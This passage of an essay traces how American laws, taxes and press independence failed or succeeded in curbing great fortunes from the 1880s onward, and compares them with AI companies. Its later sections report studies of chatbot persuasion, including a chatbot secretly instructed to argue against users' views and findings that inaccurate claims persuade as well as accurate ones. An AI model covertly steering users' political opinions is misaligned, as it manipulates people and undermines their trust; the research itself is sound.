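The short-haul rule could help both local shippers and railroads. Suppose a railroad charges $10 for a short journey on which it has no competitor, and $6 for a longer one on which it has several. Under a strict short-haul rule, it might charge $8 for both. The local shipper saves $2, while the long-distance shipper pays $2 more. The railroad has less reason to start a rate war, because every dollar it takes off the long journey now comes off the short one too. Its competitors face the same rule, so long-distance rates stay higher without a pool.

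Gilligan and colleagues also found that railroads gained more where they had more local monopoly power, and that those with failing cartels gained no more than others. This counts against Kolko's view that the Act helped railroads by propping up their cartels. But the study uses monthly share prices and measures each event over two whole months, so other news could have moved the shares.

Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, also found that railroad shares rose with the Act and fell in the 1890s when the courts cut the commission's powers. She takes this as support for Kolko. The fall is odd because, according to Landry and Stone's *The Trans-Missouri Case*, the railroads had brought the appeals themselves. Perhaps each railroad wanted to escape the rule itself but was happy for its competitors to obey it.

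On this evidence, the Act was a bargain in which railroads and local shippers both gained something, but it did not give the railroads the cartel they wanted. Even by the Mises Institute's account, a rate war in the spring of 1889 wrecked Walker's association, and rates kept falling through the 1890s. The worst signs of capture, such as Walker's new job and Olney's advice, came after the law passed.

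### The 1897 rulings and the Hepburn Act

For ten years, when the Interstate Commerce Commission found a railroad rate unreasonably high, it also said what the rate should be. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in May 1897, when it held in *ICC v. Cincinnati, N.O. & Texas Pacific Ry. Co.* that Congress had given the commission no power to set rates, either directly or by declaring which past rates had been reasonable. The commission could still reject a rate of $10, but if the railroad then charged $9.90, the commission had to start over.

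In November the Court ruled that competition on the longer route could justify a higher charge on the shorter one. Since railroads charged more for short journeys mainly because they had competitors on long ones, the ruling left little of the short-haul rule in effect. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the commission no longer had authority "to do anything of an effective character". The commission won only one of its Supreme Court appeals between 1897 and 1906, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

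Congress tried again in 1903 with the Elkins Act, which increased the penalties for rebates but did not give the commission power over rates. The Hepburn Act of June 1906 let the commission set maximum rates and gave its decisions the force of law, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2016). It also required standard bookkeeping and banned most free passes, including those that railroads gave to legislators. Federal investigators had found that Standard Oil was still getting what amounted to rebates nearly twenty years after Congress first banned them, and Lamoreaux credits their report with spurring Congress to act. Gordon notes in *Hepburn Act* that the law set no standard for a reasonable rate, so judges still made the final decision on whether a railroad was earning a fair return.

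Federal control of rates then lasted until 1980, when the Staggers Act removed most of it. *Slow Train Coming?* (Scribner 2013), a report from a free-market advocacy group, blames a century of severe regulation for nearly ruining the railroads. This may be too harsh, since the railroads also had to compete with trucks and cars, but the report's account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the commission served the railroads throughout. The regulation clearly succeeded in controlling prices after 1906. Nobody has measured whether it also reduced the railroads' influence over politicians, and a company whose prices depend on a government commission has a strong reason to keep lobbying.

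### Why the Sherman Act passed so easily

Only one member of Congress voted against the Sherman Act in 1890, and more than a dozen states had already passed antitrust laws of their own. Lamoreaux attributes the strength of feeling to a fear of big companies that Americans had always held, for political as well as economic reasons. Falling prices did not calm those fears, as the outcry over Standard Oil had shown.

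Langlois tells a less flattering story, in which the Act was part of a bargain over tariffs. Republicans wanted higher tariffs in 1890. Farmers and Democrats opposed them, partly because keeping out foreign competitors made it easier for American companies to fix prices. Senator John Sherman supported tariffs but came from Ohio, where elections were close, and an antitrust law let him offer something to the tariff's opponents. In his memoirs he called that year's tariff the most important measure of the session.

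The two accounts are compatible. Public anger gave members of Congress a reason to vote for some law against the trusts, and voting for this Act carried little political risk because its wording was vague. It outlawed restraint of trade but left judges to decide what that meant.

### The Knight ruling and the merger wave

Judges at first read the Sherman Act narrowly. In 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company bought four Philadelphia competitors, including E. C. Knight, and gained control of about 98% of American sugar refining. The government sued under the act. In January 1895 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that refining sugar was manufacturing, not commerce, so the federal power over interstate commerce did not cover it.

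The Court was stricter about agreements between separate companies. In March 1897 it ruled that railroads broke the Sherman Act when they set rates jointly, even if the rates were reasonable. Two companies therefore risked breaking the law if they agreed on a price, but seemed to be safe if they merged and set one price. Langlois argues that antitrust law thereby pushed companies to merge. The ban on pools in the 1887 Act had already encouraged railroads to combine, and by the end of the century they had formed fewer than ten large systems.

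State law made merging easier too. The New Jersey law that Standard Oil had used to keep its monopoly attracted many other companies. By 1899, 61 of the 121 state-chartered corporations with more than $10 million in capital had New Jersey charters, and by 1905 the fees had given the state a $3 million budget surplus. When Governor Woodrow Wilson got the legislature to pass strict new corporate laws, companies moved their charters to Delaware. Chesterman describes much the same problem with AI, saying that governments avoid AI laws for fear of driving companies abroad.

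From 1896 to 1904, about 1,800 companies disappeared into nearly 160 combinations. Lamoreaux estimates conservatively that about a third of these combinations started with more than 70% of their market. The Knight ruling was one cause, but many companies were also trying to end the price wars that followed the depression of 1893. Congress had already outlawed monopoly in the Sherman Act, but for its first fourteen years the law did not stop companies from forming monopolies, even in the largest wave of mergers the country had seen.

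### Breaking up Standard Oil made Rockefeller richer

In 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Northern Securities, a company that J. P. Morgan and James J. Hill had created to combine competing railroads. In 1911 it broke up Standard Oil and American Tobacco. Its reasoning in the 1911 cases became known as the rule of reason. A company did not break the law just by being big, but it did if it had gained or kept its position by shutting others out of the trade. Standard had done this so often that Chief Justice Edward White thought the case hardly open to dispute.

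The Court split Standard into 34 companies, and Standard's shareholders received shares in each. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard, now owned about a quarter of each new company. Their share prices rose sharply as investors saw how valuable the separate companies were and as cars increased the demand for petrol. According to his biographer Ron Chernow, Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to about $900 million in 1913.

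The break-up ended a monopoly and roughly coincided with a tripling of the largest fortune in the country. Rockefeller had retired from running the business by then, but he had far more money that he could spend on influence than before the government won. Breaking up an AI company in the same way would leave its founders with shares in each of the new companies.

Lamoreaux uses the meatpackers to explain why the Court did not simply attack size. A few very large companies had come to dominate the industry through innovations that made fresh meat much cheaper and easier to get. Punishing them for being big would have discouraged innovation. Congress took the same approach in 1914. The Clayton Act banned specific practices, and the new Federal Trade Commission was to identify others. But companies found ways around the new rules too. The Clayton Act limited purchases of a competitor's shares,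 for example, but until 1950 a company could buy the competitor's factories instead.

This was a sensible response to fears about big companies' economic power, but it did little about fears of their political power. A company that became enormous by making a better product could keep its position, however much political influence came with it.

The 1914 laws also did little to limit power that did not come from ownership. In the previous decade, every American corporation that wanted to raise more than $10 million had gone to Morgan's bank or one of three smaller ones, according to DeLong's *Robber Barons* (1998). Rockefeller and his associates did what Morgan asked in the financial panic of 1907, yet when Morgan died in 1913, leaving less than about $100 million, Rockefeller reportedly remarked that Morgan was "not even a very rich man". The Clayton Act did restrict one man from sitting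 on the boards of competing companies, but DeLong dates the real end of the bankers' control to the 1930s, when Congress separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which raise money for companies.

### Did antitrust reduce political influence?

No study has shown that the break-up of Standard Oil reduced its political influence. Historians can say what happened to the company's share of the oil market after 1911, but nobody has compared how often legislators gave it what it wanted before and after the break-up. The oil industry as a whole certainly kept some influence. DeLong notes that the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that also regulated oil, later propped up oil prices and so made the fortunes of Texas oil families much larger.

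The best modern evidence is about lobbying. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, asked whether concentrated industries have concentrated lobbying. If market power brings political power through lobbying, the four biggest companies in an industry should do a larger share of its lobbying when they make 90% of its sales than when they make 30%. They found no such pattern, as Fordham Law News' *Prof. Sepehr Shahshahani Co-Authors The Problem with Political Antitrust* (2023) reports, and concentrated industries did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying either.

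Studies disagree about whether mergers increase lobbying. ITIF, a think tank that opposes aggressive antitrust, found in *Oops, It Turns Out Aggressive Antitrust Would Increase Business Lobbying* (2023) that on average lobbying falls after companies merge and rises after they split. Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found that mergers are associated with more lobbying, and possibly with more campaign donations. Competition Policy International's *New Research Suggests Connections Between Market Concentration And The Exercise Of Political Power In The United States* describes their results as preliminary.

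These studies measure only spending. If one company becomes two, total lobbying spending may rise because both need an office in Washington. But the two may favor different policies, and a legislator who hears from both is freer to choose between them. McCarty and Shahshahani say that their findings do not settle every worry about economic power becoming political power. The findings do make it hard to justify a break-up as a way to reduce lobbying.

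### The income tax, lost in 1895 and won back in 1913

A tax reduces a fortune directly, whatever its owner's market share. In 1894 Congress passed a tax of 2% on incomes above $4,000, which only the well-off would have paid. The country had taxed incomes during and after the Civil War, and the Supreme Court had upheld that tax in 1881. But in May 1895 the Court struck down the new tax by five votes to four. The Constitution required "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population, and the majority ruled that a tax on income from property was a direct tax.

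Congress proposed the Sixteenth Amendment in 1909, partly because opponents of an income tax miscalculated. Critics called Senator Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island the senator from Standard Oil, and his daughter had married Rockefeller's son. Aldrich wanted to stop a group of senators who were close to passing another income tax, so he supported an amendment instead, apparently expecting that too few states would ratify it. Enough states had ratified it by February 1913.

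The first rates under the amendment were low, with a top rate in 1913 of 7% on income above $500,000. The top rate reached 77% in 1918, during the First World War, on income above $1 million. It stayed above 50% for only about six years and had fallen to 25% by 1925.

Andrew Mellon, the banker who became Treasury secretary in 1921, led the campaign to cut income tax rates. He argued that high rates did not raise much money because rich people avoided them. He pointed out that the number of people reporting incomes above $300,000 fell from 1,296 in 1916, when the top rate was 15%, to 246 in 1921, when it was 73%. Rich investors could avoid the tax by buying state and city bonds, whose interest the federal government did not tax, or by putting off selling shares that had gone up. Mellon's comparison exaggerates the effect of the tax, because 1916 was a boom year and 1921 a deep recession, but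 few historians doubt that avoidance was widespread.

Congress could have responded by taxing the bond interest, as Mellon proposed, but cutting the rates proved easier. Mellon was one of the richest men in the country and benefited greatly from the cuts. A Senate investigation found that his department had also granted generous tax reductions to companies in which he had an interest. He had helped undo much of a countermeasure within a few years, but he had good arguments for some of what he did, so it is difficult to say how much his wealth had to do with it.

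### The estate tax and Rockefeller's gifts

The estate tax of 1916 began at 1% on estates above $50,000 and rose to 10% on the part above $5 million. Congress raised the top rate to 25% the next year. But gifts were not taxed, so rich people could avoid the tax by giving their money to their children before they died.

Rockefeller passed most of his family's fortune to the next generation before he died, so it escaped the estate tax. Chernow reports that his son was worth about $20 million in 1917 and about $500 million in 1922. When Rockefeller died in 1937, after also giving hundreds of millions to charity, he left an estate of only about $26 million. Congress introduced a gift tax in 1924, repealed it in 1926 and brought it back for good in 1932. The estate tax still exists, though it now exempts nearly everyone.

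### What happened to the largest fortunes

DeLong defines a "billionaire" as someone whose fortune equals the yearly output of about 20,000 average American workers, which was a billion dollars when he wrote. This definition lets him compare the number of billionaires across a century.

| Year | Number of American "billionaires" |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 22 |
| 1918 | 30 |
| 1925 | 32 |
| 1957 | 16 |
| 1982 | 23 |
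| 1996 | 132 |

The number of very rich Americans rose during the Progressive Era and kept rising after the break-up of Standard Oil, the income tax and the estate tax. It fell only after 1929. DeLong attributes much of the fall to the banking reforms of the 1930s, because most of the great fortunes had depended on close links between industry and finance. After the reforms, an ambitious manager could no longer raise a huge sum through friendly bankers and keep a large share of the company for himself. DeLong also finds no sign that the economy grew more slowly in the decades when few people became so rich.

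His timing is good evidence that the Progressive laws did not stop very large fortunes, but weaker evidence that the banking reforms did. Share prices fell by almost 90% between 1929 and 1932, and the top income tax rate rose to 63% in 1932 and above 90% during the Second World War. The reforms, the crash and the tax increases all came within fifteen years, and a count of a few dozen people is too small to separate their effects.

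The richest 1%'s share of all wealth is a broader measure, but the early figures are poor. The census last asked people about their wealth in 1870, and estimates based on that census put the share at around 30%. Charles Spahr, a reforming economist, estimated 51% for 1890. DeLong gives a peak of about 45% around 1900. The economic historian Richard Sutch tried to reproduce Thomas Piketty's series and concluded that Piketty's nineteenth-century figures for the top 1% rest on a single mid-century observation and are weak evidence of the trend in the Gilded Age.

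Tax records provide better data from the 1910s, and researchers have used them to estimate wealth in two ways. Wojciech Kopczuk and Emmanuel Saez used estates. If one in fifty men of a certain age dies each year, each estate from a man of that age represents fifty living men with similar wealth. This method puts the top 1%'s share of wealth at roughly 35% to 40% between 1916 and 1930. Saez and Gabriel Zucman used income. If shares pay 5% a year on average, someone with $1 million in dividends probably owns about $20 million in shares. This method puts the top 1%'s share higher, at about half of all wealth just before the 1929 crash.

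Both methods can miss the wealth of people who avoid tax. Rockefeller was the richest man in America, but his estate of $26 million would make him look like an ordinary rich man in the estate records, and his son's fortune would appear there only when the son died. Tax-free bonds would not appear in the income records. The estimates therefore cannot show whether the top 1%'s share fell by a few points between 1900 and 1925. Both methods do show that it was still very high in the late 1920s and much lower by about 1950.

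### How much of the delay came from the courts

| Measure | Years from first law to effect | Effect | How long it lasted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad regulation | 19 (1887–1906) | Controlled rates and curbed rebates and free passes | Until 1980 | Worked on prices; effect on influence unknown |
| Sherman Act | 14 against a railroad merger, 21 against Standard Oil | Broke up some monopolies | Still in force | Worked late, and left the owners rich |
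| Laws of 1914 | Hard to date | Restricted some unfair practices | Still in force, with changes | No sign of less political influence |
| Income tax | 19 (1894–1913), or 23 for high rates | Took a large part of top incomes for a short time | About six years at rates above 50% | Too brief to shrink the largest fortunes |
| Estate tax | None, but avoidable until 1932 | Taxed those who did not give their money away first | Still in force | Weak without a gift tax |

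The courts slowed railroad regulation, but they account for only about half of the nineteen years. In the ten years before the rulings of 1897, the commission did not stop rebates. Congress could have restored the commission's powers in 1898 but took until 1906. It had also taken thirteen years to pass the original Act. The House first approved a bill to control rates in 1874, by 121 votes to 115, but the Senate did not debate it.

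The Supreme Court's *Wabash* ruling may also have hurried Congress into passing the 1887 Act. It came only a few months earlier and left interstate rates with no regulator. But both chambers had already passed bills before the ruling. Poole and Rosenthal point out that one cannot tell from the House votes how much the ruling mattered, because the bill members were voting on had also changed.

Presidents were at least as responsible as judges for weak early antitrust enforcement. The government brought only about eighteen Sherman Act cases from 1890 to 1901. Olney, attorney general when the government lost the Knight case, had thought the law was no good and chosen not to enforce it. The government did not sue Standard Oil until 1906, and the case took less than five years. Lamoreaux adds that the judges faced a real legal difficulty. States created and supervised corporations, and the Court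 worried that calling manufacturing interstate commerce would strip the states of their authority over it.

The income tax is the strongest case against the courts, since the Supreme Court struck it down by one vote in 1895. But the 1894 law was due to expire in 1900. Republicans, who mostly opposed the tax, controlled both houses of Congress from 1895 to 1911 and would probably have let it lapse. The ruling mattered more after about 1906, when support for the tax had grown in both parties.

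Hovenkamp (2017) argues in *Appraising the Progressive State* that special interests often do best by preventing regulation, and that the Constitution helps them by making a new rule much harder to pass than to block. In 1894, supporters of the income tax needed ordinary majorities in the House and Senate. After they lost by one vote in the Supreme Court, they needed a constitutional amendment, which required two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

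## Evidence on wealth, the press and public opinion

Someone who turns part of the public against a constitutional amendment may be able to stop it without bribing legislators. Hanna paid for pamphlets and speakers for one campaign in 1896, but the owner of a newspaper, a television network or a chatbot can reach people every day.

### Newspapers that belonged to parties

In the 1870s, political parties had more control over most American newspapers than rich businessmen did. Cities paid newspapers to print new laws, and party politicians chose which newspapers got the money. *Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova, 2009) cites a law that let Brooklyn pay up to $100,000 to four official party newspapers. Parties also gave their own papers better access to political news and told loyal members to subscribe.

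Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, used newspaper directories to trace how newspapers' declared party affiliations changed in 152 large cities. The share of political dailies that called themselves independent rose from 11% in 1870 to 62% in 1920. The 1920 share is 40% if papers that used labels such as "independent-Republican" are excluded.

A newspaper can call itself independent and still be biased, so the researchers also compared how a set of newspapers covered two scandals fifty years apart. When the Crédit Mobilier story broke in September 1872, four of the eight papers that supported President Grant did not report Ames's letter that month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. Grant won re-election in November. The 1922 scandal was that the interior secretary had leased naval oil reserves, including one at Teapot Dome in Wyoming,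 to oil companies. By then reporters had mostly stopped calling such stories lies, but Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks.

So party papers still suppressed bad news in the 1920s, but by then most people in cities could read about it in an independent paper. The comparison covers only seventeen newspapers for each scandal. Both scandals hurt Republicans, so the comparison cannot show whether Democratic papers were any less likely to suppress bad news about their own party.

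### How advertising paid for independence

Gentzkow and his co-authors explain the change as a trade-off. Suppose a party pays a newspaper $5,000 a year to ignore its scandals, and the newspaper loses 1,000 readers as a result. If advertisers pay $2 a year for each reader, the newspaper loses $2,000 and is better off taking the party's money. If they pay $10, it loses $10,000 and is better off refusing. Bigger cities and cheaper newsprint made readers more valuable, so newspapers stood to lose more money by being biased.

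Petrova tested this on 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885. A newspaper was about 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to be independent where advertising rates were one standard deviation higher (a unit based on how widely the rates varied). Rising rates explain roughly a third of the growth in independent papers over those years.

Richer places might have wanted independent papers for reasons other than advertising, so she also studied a change in Massachusetts that had nothing to do with the press. Many towns there restricted outdoor advertising after a medicine company painted its slogan on a rock near Niagara Falls, and the restrictions pushed advertisers towards newspapers. Independence rose with advertising income there too, but the estimated effect, 44 to 73 points, is too large to take literally.

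Parties could still outbid advertisers. New papers were more likely to be partisan if they started in a presidential election year. County capitals were richer than other towns nearby but had fewer independent papers, because county politicians had printing contracts to hand out. Over the whole period, 280 party papers became independent and 259 independent papers joined a party.

The full change also took a century, much longer than in the usual story. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, compared how much attention newspapers gave to their own party and to the other one. The gap shrank nearly as much between 1920 and 1980 as between 1880 and 1920. Population and wealth, which are rough proxies for advertising income, explain only a small part of the decline, and they detected no effect from the arrival of radio and television.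 Advertising clearly helped, but nobody has fully explained the decline.

A newspaper independent of political parties could also be controlled by its owner. Marcus Daly, William Clark's main rival in Montana, founded a newspaper in 1889, and the Anaconda copper company, which he had built up, owned most of the state's large dailies until 1959. The company still did not get everything it wanted, since Montana's voters passed their ban on corporate election spending in 1912.

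William Randolph Hearst owned one of the largest newspaper chains in the country and used it to promote himself. He won a seat in Congress but lost when he ran for mayor and then governor of New York, and he failed to get the Democratic nomination for president. His papers did expose other rich men, including Archbold. But while a rival owner may expose a scandal, he chooses when to do it. Hearst had copies of Archbold's letters for more than three years before he read them out in 1908, when he was campaigning for a party he had founded.

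### Investigative magazines and votes in Congress

Cheap national magazines began publishing long investigations of big business in about 1902, when Ida Tarbell's series on Standard Oil started in *McClure's*. Critics called the writers muckrakers. Within four years, Congress had passed the Hepburn Act and the government had sued Standard Oil. Most reforms of the period took longer.

Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2013), in *Media versus Special Interests*, studied how representatives and senators voted on regulation and concluded that the magazines influenced those votes. A railroad has much more reason to study railroad rates than an ordinary voter, whose single vote will not change them. A magazine that makes the subject entertaining can inform people who would never have looked it up. Any study of this kind is hard to interpret, because the magazines probably sold best where people already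 wanted reform, and representatives from those places might have voted for it anyway.

*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2020) examined 425 House votes between 2005 and 2014. When donors and constituents wanted different things, members sided with donors more often if an unrelated event dominated the news. An earthquake abroad does not change what a bill is worth to a donor, so the likely reason is that fewer voters were paying attention. The paper found no sign that members scheduled votes on which donors and constituents disagreed just after such events.

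The muckraking boom ended within about ten years. *Advertiser pressure and control of the news* compares two explanations, an advertiser boycott and a loss of interest among readers. If a boycott ended the boom, the advertising income that freed newspapers from political parties also made the press more dependent on business. If readers lost interest, no law could have kept the magazines investigating, though a publisher with another source of income might have continued.

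### The foundations and the Walsh Commission

Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie also put money into foundations, which paid for schools, universities and research. In 1915 the Commission on Industrial Relations, a federal inquiry chaired by the lawyer Frank Walsh, reported on whether these foundations gave the two men control over what Americans learned. It had started looking closely at Rockefeller after the Colorado coal strike of 1913–14, in which militia and company guards attacked a strikers' camp at Ludlow. His family controlled the largest coal company involved.

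The commission's staff calculated that the two groups of foundations had at least $250 million and an annual income of at least $13.5 million, twice what the federal government spent on education and social services. Several colleges had dropped their religious affiliations to qualify for Carnegie money, and the staff argued that such colleges would change their teaching too. The staff also had letters about the Rockefeller Foundation's study of labour relations. Rockefeller's son and an associate had invited Mackenzie King, a future Canadian prime minister, to run the study, and wrote that they wanted his help in their capacity as owners and directors of large industries.

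The letters are good evidence of a conflict of interest. The colleges are weaker evidence of control over ideas, because a college may care much less about its church connection than about what its economists teach. The commissioners were also divided, with Walsh and the labour members signing the staff report while the employers and the other members wrote their own.

The staff wanted large general-purpose foundations to get a federal charter, publish their accounts, and give Congress notice before starting new kinds of work. Congress did not pass this plan, and it did not regulate private foundations strictly until 1969, 54 years after Walsh's report. The 1969 law largely barred them from lobbying and made them pay out a minimum amount each year.

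The 1969 law left companies considerable freedom to use charity for influence. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi studied the foundations of large American companies and found that a foundation gave more to charities in a congressman's district when he joined a committee that mattered to the company. They estimate that about 6% of corporate charitable giving is political in this sense. This is two and a half times what companies give through PACs, and taxpayers subsidise it.

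In a second study, with Brad Hackinen, they examined comments on proposed federal regulations. After a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company and to use similar language. An official reading the comments might think that two independent groups agreed. The grants may go to groups that already agreed with the company, but the official would still not know that the company had funded the non-profit.

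### Television owners and votes

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Cable companies normally pay a channel for the right to show it, but Murdoch paid them about $10 a subscriber to carry his. By 2000, still only about a fifth of towns in the main study of its effects had the channel, so Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan could compare them with similar towns that did not. They found that Fox raised the Republican share of that year's presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The effect was small in most places, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

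Fox's effect on voting probably grew with its audience. People watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable box, and Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used this to estimate the effect. Their model implies that without Fox the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure is less certain than the comparison of towns because it depends on the model's assumptions about people who watch a lot of Fox.

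A single television channel can change more votes where parties are weak. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that access to NTV, a private channel that opposed the government, cut the government party's vote by about 9 percentage points in Russia's 1999 parliamentary election.

Sinclair, which owns local television stations across the United States, provides a better test of whether owners change what stations broadcast. The evidence above doesn't show this, since a conservative channel might simply be giving conservative viewers what they want. Martin and Joshua McCrain compared stations that Sinclair bought in 2017 with other stations in the same cities. The new Sinclair stations increased national political coverage by about a quarter, mostly by cutting coverage of local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. They gained no viewers and may have lost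 a few. The change was visible within months, so an owner can alter content quickly, even without demand from viewers.

A news source can affect votes in ways other than through its slant. In an experiment that Petrova describes, researchers gave people free newspaper subscriptions before an election, and those who received *The Washington Post* were about 8% more likely to vote Democratic. But those who received the conservative *Washington Times* also moved towards the Democrat, so the owner's politics did not determine which party readers moved towards.

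### Who ranks the feed

Social media companies decide the order in which users see posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this ordering on X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in 2022. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to see posts either as ranked by X's algorithm or in chronological order.

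After seven weeks, people who had switched from the time-ordered feed to X's ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. One of the researchers told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that the effects ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Users did not change which party they identified with.

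Switching the ranking off did not reverse the effect. X's ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found so little. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two of them, in which researchers reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources or reshared posts and found no effect on polarised opinions. But the participants had already used the platforms for years, so reducing their exposure then may not have undone its earlier effects.

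The experiment shows how much power the owner of a feed has, whether or not he sets out to use it. It does not show that Musk ordered the rightward shift on X. Twitter's own researchers had found in data from 2020, two years before he bought the company, that its ranking favoured right-wing politicians over left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they studied.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and found that they reduced polarisation without making people less engaged. The researchers had to recruit people willing to install a browser extension, because only the companies can change the ranking for everyone.

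### How far chatbots shift political views

A chatbot can answer each person's objections, which no newspaper could do. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not close the gap.

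The AI won mainly by writing more. It sent about 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

The AI also got people to act, raising more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did, relative to a neutral conversation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to a chatbot made people over 10 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so a test of opinions can poorly predict what people will do.

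All of these people had agreed to take part in a conversation designed by researchers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a kind of persuasion closer to what a company might try in secret. They built a chatbot with the features of commercial ones and let 3,160 American voters use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

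Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on the payment, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 points and the hidden arguments by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The hidden version failed partly because people rarely talk to chatbots about politics. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, the subject never came up for 40% of the group. Those who did see it changed their minds only a little, perhaps because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a real argument. Users still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

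A company could try harder to persuade users than the researchers did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, and told it to be subtle. Training a model to persuade might work better. But a stronger effort would also be easier to notice, as in May 2025, when Musk's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. His company, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

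The effects of even the best persuasion fade:

| What people did | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed politics with an AI (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | Up to 52% larger than reading a message | 36–42% of the effect left after a month |
| Discussed policy with an AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Discussed policy with a human (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months, indistinguishable from zero |
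| Discussed social media with a chatbot told to favour it (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |

The first row comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study in the UK. Together these results suggest that a single conversation is a poor way to gain lasting influence over opinion. But if someone can persuade voters to have the conversation in the month before an election, a shift that lasts a month could be enough to change the result, and the winner stays in office for years.

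Hackenburg and colleagues point out that both rich campaigns and AI companies could gain from this. Rich campaigns may get access to better AI than their opponents. The companies may gain even if everyone has equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. This power would matter even if no one started a political conversation, since it would affect campaigns that already wanted to use AI.

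### What technology fortunes have bought

Technology fortunes have bought many news outlets and platforms, but the evidence that owners changed the content varies a lot.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought *The Washington Post* in 2013 for $250 million. For eleven years there was little public evidence that he interfered. In October 2024 he stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and in February 2025 he announced that its opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets. These decisions prove that he influenced the opinion pages, but not that he changed the news coverage, which continued to include critical stories about Amazon.

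Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter and openly changed its rules on what people could post, though his effect on how it ranks posts is less clear. David Ellison, whose father Larry co-founded Oracle, took control of CBS News in August 2025 when his company merged with Paramount, and two months later chose a new editor-in-chief from outside television. Choosing an editor is a real power, but nobody has yet measured how the new ownership changed CBS's coverage, as Martin and McCrain did for stations bought by Sinclair. Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, owns 15% of the venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, has owned *Time* since 2018, and no study has shown that he slants it.

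Technology money also funds research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs OpenResearch, a non-profit that studied what happens when people receive $1,000 a month. Its researchers found that recipients worked slightly less, which is not the result an advocate of such payments would want. Velez and his colleagues had a grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving is known for its concern about the dangers of AI, so a finding that one of those dangers is small does not appear to have been shaped by the funder's views either. Such funders are more likely to influence which questions researchers study, as the Walsh Commission's staff feared, and that is much harder to measure than bias in the answers.

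Technology companies own platforms but have not been able to control public opinion about themselves, as hostility to data centres shows. An owner may find it easier to keep a subject out of the news than to make people like something they can see near their homes.

### Which protections still have an income

Commercial independence worked best against parties because most newspaper owners needed the money they would lose by being biased. It works less well against an owner who doesn't need the money. After Bezos blocked the endorsement, more than 250,000 people cancelled their subscriptions, around a tenth of the total. That would have ruined many nineteenth-century publishers, but it was a tiny loss to a man worth about $200 billion. Musk likewise carried on after X lost about half of its advertising income in his first year as owner.

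American newspapers have also lost most of their advertising income, which fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to less than $10 billion in 2022, while Google and Meta became the largest sellers of advertising in the world. Subscriptions have replaced enough of that income to support *The New York Times* and a few other national papers, but not most local ones. More than a third of American newspapers have closed since 2005. Where papers have closed, readers have lost the kind of competitor that made it hard for party papers to hide the Teapot Dome scandal.

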